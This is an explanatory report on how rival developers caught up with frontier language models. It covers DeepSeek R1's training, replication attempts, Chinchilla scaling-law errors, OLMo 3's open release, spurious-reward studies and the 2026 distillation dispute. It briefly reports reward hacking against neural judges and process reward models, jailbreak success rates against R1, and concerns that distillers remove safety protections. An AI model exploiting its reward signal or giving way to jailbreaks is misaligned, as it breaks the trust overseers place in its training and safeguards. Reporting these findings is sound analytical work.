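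DeepSeek used the neural judges only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in stage 4, because longer use led to reward hacking. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) plausibly explains the order of the stages by saying that reasoning skills are fragile at first, so the model has to consolidate them before it is trained with the riskier rewards.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) |
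|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| After stage 1 | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| After stage 2 | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| After stage 3 | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8% | 83.3% |

R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME and four points lower on the GPQA science questions. The four-stage procedure mostly made a model that was already good at solving problems usable as a product. The simple recipe for R1-Zero was the valuable part for a developer trying to learn how to make a model reason.

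### The attempts that failed

DeepSeek had also tried the ideas that outsiders suspected were behind o1, including process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning. Guo and colleagues list three problems with them. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels are unreliable and human labels are too expensive in bulk. Finally, the model in training learns to exploit the reward model, which developers then have to retrain.

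DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, but it failed for different reasons. A language model can continue a text in vastly more ways than a Go player can move, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could branch. The model then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also depended on a network that could judge unfinished solutions, and this network proved hard to train.

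Model size was another obstacle. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both started to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. DeepSeek saw large gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more.

Guo and colleagues say that their failures don't prove these approaches can't work. OpenAI has not disclosed whether o1 used any of them. So although R1 is a case of catch-up, nobody outside OpenAI can say how closely it replicates o1's method.

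A team that read this list of failures in January 2025 could skip months of work on trees.

### What the $294,000 paid for

DeepSeek revised the paper for publication in *Nature* in 2025 and added a table of training costs, which total $294,000. The table assumes a rental price of $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 GPU.

| Item | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Data for supervised fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
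| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 GPUs for about 198 hours and R1 on the same number for about 80 hours. The table leaves out the base model, preliminary experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, failed attempts and salaries.

A developer without a strong base model could not have trained R1 for $294,000, because that figure leaves out the base model, which took most of the compute. The formula used for Llama's training compute gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training DeepSeek-V3-Base. Epoch AI estimates that all of R1's training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so pre-training accounts for roughly four fifths of the total.

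Epoch AI estimates that o1 took ten times as much compute, about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but calls this figure speculative. The estimate assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used comparatively little compute for post-training. The tenfold difference is therefore mostly in the compute used to train the two base models, and o1's base model is a guess. The comparison provides almost no evidence about whether DeepSeek's reinforcement learning was more efficient than OpenAI's.

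### Thirty points instead of 47

DeepSeek described its method much more openly than OpenAI had, but other researchers still struggled to reproduce its results. A team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong reported one such attempt in *DAPO*, published on 17 March 2025, eight weeks after R1. The team worked with Qwen2.5-32B, a much smaller base model than R1's, rather than trying to rebuild R1 itself. DeepSeek had also tested reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B and reached 47% on AIME 2024.

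The team's first run with plain GRPO reached only 30%. Other groups had run into similar trouble, and the team suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out critical details. It then found four changes that together raised the score to 50%. The table adds them one at a time, with the change to the treatment of overlong answers split into two parts.

| Training setup | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
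| + ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36% |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + gradual penalty for overlong answers | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% |
| DeepSeek's run on the same base model | 47% |

*Overlong reward shaping* deals with answers cut off at the maximum length. The team at first penalized all of them, which sometimes meant penalizing sound reasoning just because it was long. Ignoring these answers made training more stable. The team later replaced this rule with a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to a full point at 20,480.

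*Clip-Higher* loosens a limit in GRPO. To keep training stable, GRPO restricts how far one update can change a token's probability, usually to 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise almost to certainty. Tokens that are already likely therefore soon dominate, and the model writes nearly the same answer every time, so it stops discovering new approaches. The team raised the upper limit to 28% and left the lower one at 20%.

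The third change, *token-level loss*, corrects the weighting of long answers. Plain GRPO averages the loss over the tokens within each answer and then over the answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts only a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. The model therefore learns too little from good long solutions and receives too little correction for long stretches of gibberish. The team gave every token in the group the same weight, which added only one point to the score but made training steadier.

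*Dynamic sampling* replaces questions from which the model can't learn. If all 16 answers to a question are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. The share of questions that the model always gets right also grows as it improves. The team discarded questions with all-correct or all-wrong answers and kept drawing new ones until each batch was full of questions with mixed results.

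The 20-point gain shows that small details of the algorithm can decide whether a known method works well. It is weaker evidence about which details DeepSeek used. The gain from each change may also depend on the order in which the team added the changes. The final lead of three points over DeepSeek is hard to interpret because the team trained only on mathematics, while DeepSeek also used programming and science questions. The two groups also sampled answers with different settings in testing. The team says it needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek, but dynamic sampling throws away some of the answers it generates, so this doesn't mean the team used half the computing.

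DeepSeek later confirmed one of the ByteDance team's findings, that raising the clipping limit helps. In the revised paper, Guo and colleagues write that the limit "plays a crucial role in training" and that setting it too low makes the model worse. In the first stage of reinforcement learning for R1, they raised it from the usual 0.2 to 10, a much larger increase than the ByteDance team's. A token with a probability of 0.01 could then rise to as much as 0.11 in one update.

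The revised paper still leaves some details of the training data unclear. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or about 333,000 questions, which DeepSeek describes as 1.6 passes through its data. That implies a collection of about 208,000 questions, but DeepSeek's table of training data lists only about 80,000 reasoning questions. The table may describe a different stage of the work. DeepSeek also writes that it has released the training data, but the paper has "xxx" where the web address should be.

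### Did R1 match o1?

R1 clearly outscored o1-preview in mathematics and programming, but its scores were closer to those of the full o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. The o1-preview scores in the table come from OpenAI's announcement, and the others come from DeepSeek's paper. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China.

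| Test | o1-preview | o1 (December 2024) | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 44.6% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 1258 | 2061 | 2029 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 73.3% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | – | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (factual knowledge) | – | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 matched o1 on tasks whose answers a program can easily check, which were also the tasks DeepSeek's rewards covered best. R1 was well behind o1 in factual knowledge, which depends more on the base model. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on realistic software tasks because checking them took too long, and it expected the next version to do better on them.

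Some of these questions may have appeared in the training data in another form, since DeepSeek's filter could remove only close textual matches. The 2025 AIME is a better test because it was new when DeepSeek ran it. R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. In the week after R1's release, it ranked joint first with o1 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers, after correction for writing style. R1 is three points behind o1 on Epoch AI's index, and it also fell short of o1 in the stricter comparison by Cloutier and colleagues.

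R1 was also much easier to misuse than o1. DeepSeek tested several models with *jailbreaks*, prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. R1 gave unsafe answers in 86% of cases and o1 in 12%. DeepSeek's service adds a filter that reduced R1's unsafe answers to 4%, but people who download the weights have to build their own filter.

The lag of 130 days is therefore fair for o1-preview, and for o1 in mathematics, because OpenAI had already published the full model's AIME score in September. It is too short for o1's whole range of abilities. R1's weights are still available, but OpenAI has retired o1-preview from its API, so outsiders can no longer rerun it there to settle the matter.

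### Knowing that it can be done

Epoch AI suggests that a breakthrough may speed up rivals because once one laboratory shows that something is possible, others become willing to spend heavily on it. It calls this a "four minute mile" effect, named after a running record that other athletes soon matched. Epoch AI cites the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although public information was limited.

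The months after o1-preview fit this idea, as several laboratories produced reasoning models in quick succession. Before the end of 2024, Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, which scored higher than o1-preview on AIME, at 50%, but far lower on GPQA (54.5% against 73.3%).

Such proof may also have kept DeepSeek going after its first experiments, on small models, failed. A team that had never heard of o1 could reasonably have concluded that reinforcement learning doesn't teach models to reason, whereas one that knew of o1 had reason to suspect its own setup and try a larger model. This is a guess, since DeepSeek has not explained why it persisted.

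There is a good argument that o1 mattered less than this suggests. DeepSeek already had GRPO, and several developers were getting base models strong enough for the method at about the same time, so reasoning models might have appeared in early 2025 anyway. Guo and colleagues mention an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model "prior to the launch" of o1, in which reinforcement learning raised the AIME score to 22%. This could mean that DeepSeek ran the experiment before September 2024, or only that Alibaba had released the base model by then. If DeepSeek was already getting such results before o1, OpenAI's announcement mainly confirmed plans that DeepSeek already had.

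OpenAI's announcement also named reinforcement learning and chains of thought as the ingredients of o1's success, which ruled out many other explanations. Qin and colleagues had read the announcement but still spent their first weeks on reasoning trees. DeepSeek explored trees too, but it had the resources to test the idea, abandon it and try something simpler on a model with 671 billion parameters.

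For a well-funded laboratory, knowing that the method worked probably mattered more than the missing details. If o1 prompted DeepSeek's work, DeepSeek found those details for itself in at most 130 days. The details mattered more to groups with less computing power. The ByteDance team published its open recipe only after DeepSeek had explained R1-Zero, and it still had to find corrections worth 20 points, which it did within eight weeks of R1's release.

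## Chinchilla and OLMo 3: what outsiders can check with and without the details

When the ByteDance team's first run fell short of DeepSeek's score, the team had to guess which details DeepSeek's paper had left out. Missing details also make it harder to check a published result or explain why one model beats another. In 2022 DeepMind published a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text, but not the measurements behind it, and outsiders took two years to find a mistake in one of its calculations. In late 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, released its OLMo 3 models together with their training data, code and checkpoints.

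### The Chinchilla law

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so doubling one means halving the other. To find the best split, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

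L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the loss of a perfect model, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly those two terms shrink.

Making the model 1% bigger cuts the second term by about α%, and adding 1% more text cuts the third by about β%. At the best split, both changes lower the loss by the same amount, since otherwise the developer could lower the loss further by shifting compute between model size and text. The best N therefore grows in proportion to Cᵃ, where C is the compute and a = β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, a is 0.5, so a developer with 100 times the compute should make the model ten times bigger and train it on ten times as much text.

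Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent a in three ways. In two, they looked directly for the model size with the lowest loss at each compute budget, and got 0.50 and 0.49. In the third, they used the formula and got 0.46. OpenAI researchers had published a law in 2020 with an exponent of 0.73. Under that law, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times bigger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers had similarly favored larger models over more text when they built GPT-3, Gopher and other large models, training each on about 300 billion tokens, or one to two tokens per parameter.

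DeepMind tested its advice by training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and used the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. DeepMind trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a knowledge test covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3.

Many developers adopted Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter as a rule of thumb. Chinchilla also showed that a follower can copy a leader's mistakes. DeepMind estimated that a model of GPT-3's size needed 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times as many as OpenAI had used. Meta copied GPT-3's size for OPT-175B, and with it an inefficient choice that OpenAI had published.

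*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model. A developer who expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained for longer. Meta used about 39 tokens per parameter for Llama 3.1 405B, and Ai2 used about 170 for the larger OLMo 3 model.

### Recovering the data from a figure

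Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that their third method favoured smaller models than the other two, and attributed this to a slight curvature in their results. Readers could not easily test that explanation, because DeepMind had not published each run's loss.

But a figure in the paper showed the runs as dots, positioned by model size and compute and coloured by loss. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, converted the figure into a file listing every dot's coordinates and colour, then matched these to the axis labels and colour scale. The scale had 256 shades, so they could read each loss only to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs, excluded five with unusually high losses, and fitted the same formula to the rest.

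| | DeepMind's fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| α (model size) | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β (training text) | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| E (loss of a perfect model) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| a = β/(α + β) | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | About 70 | About 20 |

The ratios in the last row vary somewhat with the compute budget. At Gopher's budget, DeepMind's constants give an optimum of about 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, or 60 tokens per parameter. The refitted constants give about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, which is close to what DeepMind used for Chinchilla. So DeepMind trained Chinchilla at a sensible ratio but published a formula that gives a much higher one.

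The reported uncertainty was also implausibly small. DeepMind gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for a, and Besiroglu and colleagues found an 80% interval about 50 times as wide. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so a range as narrow as DeepMind's would have required about 600,000 runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

One of the DeepMind paper's lead authors then explained what had gone wrong. Fitting software adjusts the constants step by step and stops when further steps hardly reduce the error. DeepMind had averaged the error over all runs instead of adding it up, which made the error values so small that the software stopped too early. It also stopped too early when the team refitted the formula to random samples of its runs to measure the uncertainty. The constants barely moved from their starting values, so every refit gave nearly the same answer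 and the result looked extremely precise.

DeepMind also rounded β to 0.28 in the paper, which alone makes the third term about 13% too large for 100 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues found the more exact value in comments DeepMind left in the paper's source file.

According to the refitted law, a developer using DeepMind's constants at Gopher's compute budget would have wasted about a tenth of it, though its model would have been smaller and taken less compute to run. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer would waste nearly a quarter. Even the refitted law is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at that scale.

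*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the exercise with more exact software and 115 points from the paper. It again found an interval more than forty times as wide as DeepMind's. Starting each refit from the finished fit, a common shortcut, reproduced the narrow interval, so nothing suggests that DeepMind deliberately misreported its results.

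A follower can also fit the law to its own training runs, but it needs runs with different numbers of tokens per parameter. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) proves that the uncertainty becomes very large if all the runs use the same number. Because α and β are nearly equal, the second and third terms then shrink at almost the same rate, and the fit can't separate their effects.

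### Why OpenAI's earlier law was different

Checking OpenAI's 2020 scaling law took much more work. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues did more than 900 training runs with models of up to 901 million parameters. They first imitated OpenAI's setup and got an exponent close to 0.88, which was OpenAI's value before a correction lowered it to 0.73. They then changed one thing at a time. The table shows the results on one of their two datasets.

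| Training setup | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Imitation of OpenAI's setup | 0.84 |
| + count the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| + shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| + tune the training settings for each model size | 0.50 |

OpenAI had left the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into a prediction of the next token, out of its compute count. This matters little for a big model but misses most of the computation in a very small one. OpenAI had also used the same *warm-up*, an early period in which the learning rate gradually rises, for all its models. The warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which for the smallest models was longer than the best length for the entire training run. It had also used the same large batches of text for every model, so small models got only a few hundred updates.

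DeepMind had instead suspected that OpenAI went wrong by not lowering the learning rate on a schedule that matched the length of each run. When Porian and colleagues tested this, a matching schedule moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. They reached 0.50 without lowering the learning rate at all.

Porian and colleagues could not use OpenAI's private dataset, so they show what probably caused the difference but do not prove it. Besiroglu and colleagues had most of the data points, so they could identify DeepMind's mistake more precisely without training any models. Porian and colleagues published their own data, code and checkpoints, so others can check their work without reconstructing the data from a chart.

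### What Ai2 released with OLMo 3

OLMo 3 comes in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ai2 published the 5.9 trillion tokens of its main training mixture, the larger pool of 9 trillion tokens behind it, and the data for all later stages. Anyone can also download the training code, text-cleaning tools, evaluation code, training logs and checkpoints from every stage. For groups that can't afford to train on trillions of tokens, Ai2 prepared samples of 150 billion and 10 billion tokens.

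Ai2 trained OLMo 3 Think, its first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, in about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $2.75 million. The usual formula gives about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the main pre-training run, a third of the figure for DeepSeek-V3. Post-training took nine of the 56 days because there is little theory on how to choose the settings, so the team had to try several at each stage. Ai2 later ran the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce OLMo 3.1 Think.

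The $2.75 million does not cover the work of finding the recipe, which Ai2 did on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. A developer trying to catch up could now skip much of that work.

The table compares OLMo 3.1 Think with two open-weight models of similar size and with K2-V2, a bigger fully open model from the research group LLM360. Ai2 ran the tests.

| Test | OLMo 3.1 Think (32B) | Qwen 3 (32B) | Gemma 3 (27B) | K2-V2 (70B) |
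|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 78.1 | 70.9 | 22.9 | 70.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 | 39.0 | 78.4 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 | 31.3 | 57.7 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 86.4 | 88.8 | 74.6 | 88.4 |
| GPQA (science) | 57.5 | 67.3 | 45.0 | 64.0 |

Alibaba's Qwen 3 beat OLMo 3.1 Think on nine of the sixteen tests that Ai2 reports, mostly by small margins. OLMo did better at following instructions and on three of the four mathematics tests. Google's Gemma 3 had a low mathematics score, which is unsurprising because it is not a reasoning model.

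Ettinger and colleagues say they came this close to Qwen 3 with about six times fewer training tokens. For two models of the same size, this means about six times less pre-training compute. But Ai2's post-training data includes synthetic examples with long chains of thought, and Epoch AI counts the pipeline as partly distillation. Some of OLMo's ability therefore comes from the work other developers did to build the models that wrote those examples, which the token count does not include. For this reason, Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. It is also an upper limit on what Ai2's own methods and data selection could have saved.

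OLMo 3 was far behind the frontier even when it came out. OLMo 3.1 Think scored 80.6% on AIME 2024, about the same as OpenAI's o1 a year earlier. Its GPQA score was well below the 73.3% o1-preview had reached in September 2024. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a far larger open-weight model, scored 90% on GPQA in April 2026.

K2-V2, another fully open model, has overtaken OLMo 3 in some areas. The January 2026 version of its base model scored 73 on Ai2's set of mathematics tests, compared with 62 for OLMo 3's base model. Judging by Mozilla's count of notable open releases, the companies behind the strongest open-weight models have not followed Ai2 in making their models fully open.

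### Random rewards and the missing training data

Researchers who study reinforcement learning often start from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, whose weights are public but whose training data is not. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) showed the risk of this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. In an earlier version of the results, described in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, rewarding only wrong answers raised the score by 21.2 points.

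The same treatment barely improved Meta's Llama models or OLMo 2, and sometimes made them worse. A research group that tested a new reward only on Qwen could therefore have mistaken a quirk of Qwen for a good method.

Random rewards favour good and bad answers equally, so their effects should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues argue that they don't because GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability, which biases training towards whatever the model already tends to write. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math often solved problems by writing Python-like code without running it. It was more accurate when it did so, and *Spurious Rewards* argues that training simply made this habit more common.

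Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the model had been trained on the test questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they gave it the first 60% of each question and asked it to continue. The table shows how often it reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
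| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0% | 0% |

Alibaba released the model in September 2024, before the last two tests existed. Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions when shown only part of each one. This is hard to explain except by contamination, meaning that the training text included test questions and their solutions. The finding also casts some doubt on other results. For example, the ByteDance team evaluated its reinforcement-learning recipe on AIME 2024 using a larger Qwen2.5 model, which Wu and colleagues did not test.

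Wu and colleagues tested whether contamination explains the effect of random rewards by generating new arithmetic problems that could not have been in anyone's training data. On these, only correct rewards led to steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They conclude that spurious rewards help the model recall memorised answers. But long sums with random numbers differ from competition mathematics, and an approach that helps with one may not help with the other. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out the explanation that Shao and colleagues gave.

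Wu and colleagues found that the base model did much worse when they put questions in Alibaba's official chat format, so part of the gain from training may only be the model adjusting to that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar objection to several reinforcement-learning papers, arguing that the trained model should at least beat the original model given a good prompt.

Later studies disagree about whether the training switches Qwen from reasoning to recall. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this idea. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes it, partly because none of its training datasets appear among the sources that Alibaba listed for Qwen2.5-Math. That list is weak evidence, though, because copies of a question can turn up on any web page. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, considers the question open. It notes that the studies used different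 prompts, models and clipping limits, and that tests older than a model can make any reward look useful.

If Alibaba published the training text, researchers could search it for the test questions. If they found some, they could check whether random rewards help only on those questions. With intermediate checkpoints, they could also repeat the experiment on versions of the model from before and after training on the pages that contain them. The most convincing test would be to remove those pages, train again and see whether the effect disappears. A text search can miss translated or reworded questions, but retraining without the pages it finds would still narrow down the explanations considerably.

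All of this is possible with OLMo. Ai2 released a version called RL-Zero for such studies, and removed overlaps between its reinforcement-learning questions and the earlier training data. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used intermediate checkpoints of OLMo 2 to study random rewards. When the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens, the results of training differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the tokens. The prompt can therefore bring out abilities that random updates then reinforce. The researchers saw the same pattern in Qwen and Llama, so contamination is unlikely to be the full explanation. However, experiments on OLMo cannot show what was in Qwen's training data.

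### Can outsiders compare closed models at all?

With Qwen, researchers at least have the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* argues that closed models are unsuitable for most research that evaluates, compares or explains language models, partly because developers change their products, sometimes without announcing it. For example, OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, and their scores on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60%. Developers also retire old models, after which nobody can repeat experiments on them.

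The hidden parts of a closed product, such as extra instructions, filters or a calculator, make it unclear how much of a test score comes from the language model. Most closed services also return only text, without the probabilities that some tests use. To test a model's grammar, for example, researchers prefer to compare the probabilities it gives to a correct sentence and an incorrect one.

The most capable models are closed, and fully open ones trail them by a year or more. Results from small open models also may not hold for large ones. DeepSeek, for example, got large gains from reinforcement learning only on its bigger models. The paper argues that a high reported score is still no reason to choose a closed model if nobody can rely on the comparison. This argument holds for a researcher who wants to explain how models work, but not for one who needs to know what the best models can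 do.

Outside evaluations can still rank closed models. The paper accepts that a high score from a closed model proves that some system can do the task, and most estimates of lag need little more than that. Customers and governments usually care about the whole product anyway, including its hidden tools. Evaluators can also control some conditions, as CAISI did with supporting software and computing budgets. CAISI and Cloutier et al. both put GLM-5.2 six months behind the frontier, although they used different tests.

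Such rankings are less reliable when two models are close together, because an unannounced update or a different hidden prompt could reverse their order. They also don't show why one model ranks higher than the other.

### Dividing a gap into method, data and compute

Suppose a closed model scores ten points higher than an open one. The closed model's developer may have used better methods, better data or more compute. To measure how much each contributed, researchers would have to train models with all eight combinations of the two developers' methods, data and compute. Outsiders can see only two of the eight, the finished models, and those two scores are consistent with any split of the ten points among methods, data and compute.

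Leading developers rarely disclose how much compute they used, and two published estimates for GPT-4 differed by a factor of more than 100. Even if outsiders knew the compute, they couldn't separate the effect of the training methods from that of the data. Qwen 3 and OLMo 3 are unusually easy to compare, because outsiders know the size of both models and roughly how much text each developer used. They can conclude that Ai2 made up for a sixfold disadvantage in compute, but they can't tell how much better text, better methods or distillation each contributed. Alibaba withheld the training data and did not release the base model of Qwen 3 32B, so researchers also can't separate the effect of its pre-training from that of its post-training.

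With two fully open models, researchers could train the missing combinations, at least at a small scale, but the results would depend on that scale. Epoch AI points out that some innovations, including the Transformer, save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, so a method's contribution can't be a fixed number of points. By contrast, when Porian and colleagues shortened the warm-up and tuned the training settings for each model size, the loss of their smallest models fell substantially, but that of their largest hardly changed.

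## Claude's outputs as training data: the distillation dispute of 2026

The comparison between OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 could not show how much OLMo 3 benefited from training examples written by stronger models. In 2026 the same question about Chinese developers led to a dispute between companies and then between governments. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Shanghai developer MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with its Claude models to train their own.

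Distillation is an ordinary practice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) how companies use it to make small versions of large models that answer faster, cost less to run or fit on a personal device. Anthropic acknowledges that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models, but it objects to competitors distilling them without permission. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the three companies gained access through resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

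### What Anthropic counted

In September, Anthropic published a second set of figures in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). By then it had found further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. The table gives Anthropic's counts where it published them.

| Developer | Reported in February | Reported in September | Skills targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – | Coding, use of software tools |
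| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) | Coding, tool use, data analysis, images |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million (May to July) | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Z.ai | – | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) | Reasoning, hacking |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) | Coding |

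MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of the exchanges, while DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies accused in February, accounted for less than 1%. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours.

The companies used some exchanges for purposes other than giving a model examples to imitate. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which provided a reward for reinforcement learning on tasks where no program can check the result. It also asked Claude to reword politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid censored topics. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning text it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude as an engineering assistant, for instance to build training environments.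 The number of exchanges is therefore only a rough measure of how much training data a company obtained.

Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passed off the answers as their own models' work, and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Some contained confidential material, including surveillance data from a user who Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military.

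### The evidence and the replies

Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns "with high confidence". It relied on IP addresses, shared payment methods, the timing of requests and other technical data. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and matched data from Moonshot's requests with the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's published product plans.

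This is the kind of evidence one would expect if the accusation were true, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic has not published the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported controls on chip exports to China. In the February post, it argued that the companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models and was therefore no sign that the controls had failed. The exchange counts don't establish that, because even if correct, they show only that the companies collected a lot of material, not how much it improved their models.

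A Chinese model introducing itself as Claude is weak evidence that it was trained on Claude's outputs, because users have posted many chatbot conversations on the web, and a model can pick up the name from ordinary pre-training text. If Anthropic is right about Moonshot and DeepSeek, it is also possible that the user really was talking to Claude. Comparisons of writing style have similar problems. Epoch AI describes an analysis of overused words and phrases that seemed to show DeepSeek switching from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI did not know how much weight to give the analysis, and had also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

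Eleven days before Anthropic made its accusation, OpenAI told a US House committee in a memo that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026). The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* reports that OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models automatically and had disguised where their requests came from. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* adds that Google published similar evidence, and that OpenAI believed the campaigns aimed to recreate its whole training process.

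DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately answer questions about OpenAI's memo, and none of the three accused companies had responded to Anthropic when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Moonshot later denied that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A company can improve its architecture and also train on Claude's answers, so both explanations could be true.

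### From company complaints to government policy

The White House took up the complaint in April. In a memo described by ASIS International, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that foreign developers could use distillation to release products that seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, and could deliberately remove safety protections. The same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill on distillation. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of what it called the "largest known distillation attack" (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to improve Kimi K3.

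American officials also raised the matter directly with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July. According to Reuters reporting in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It was open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

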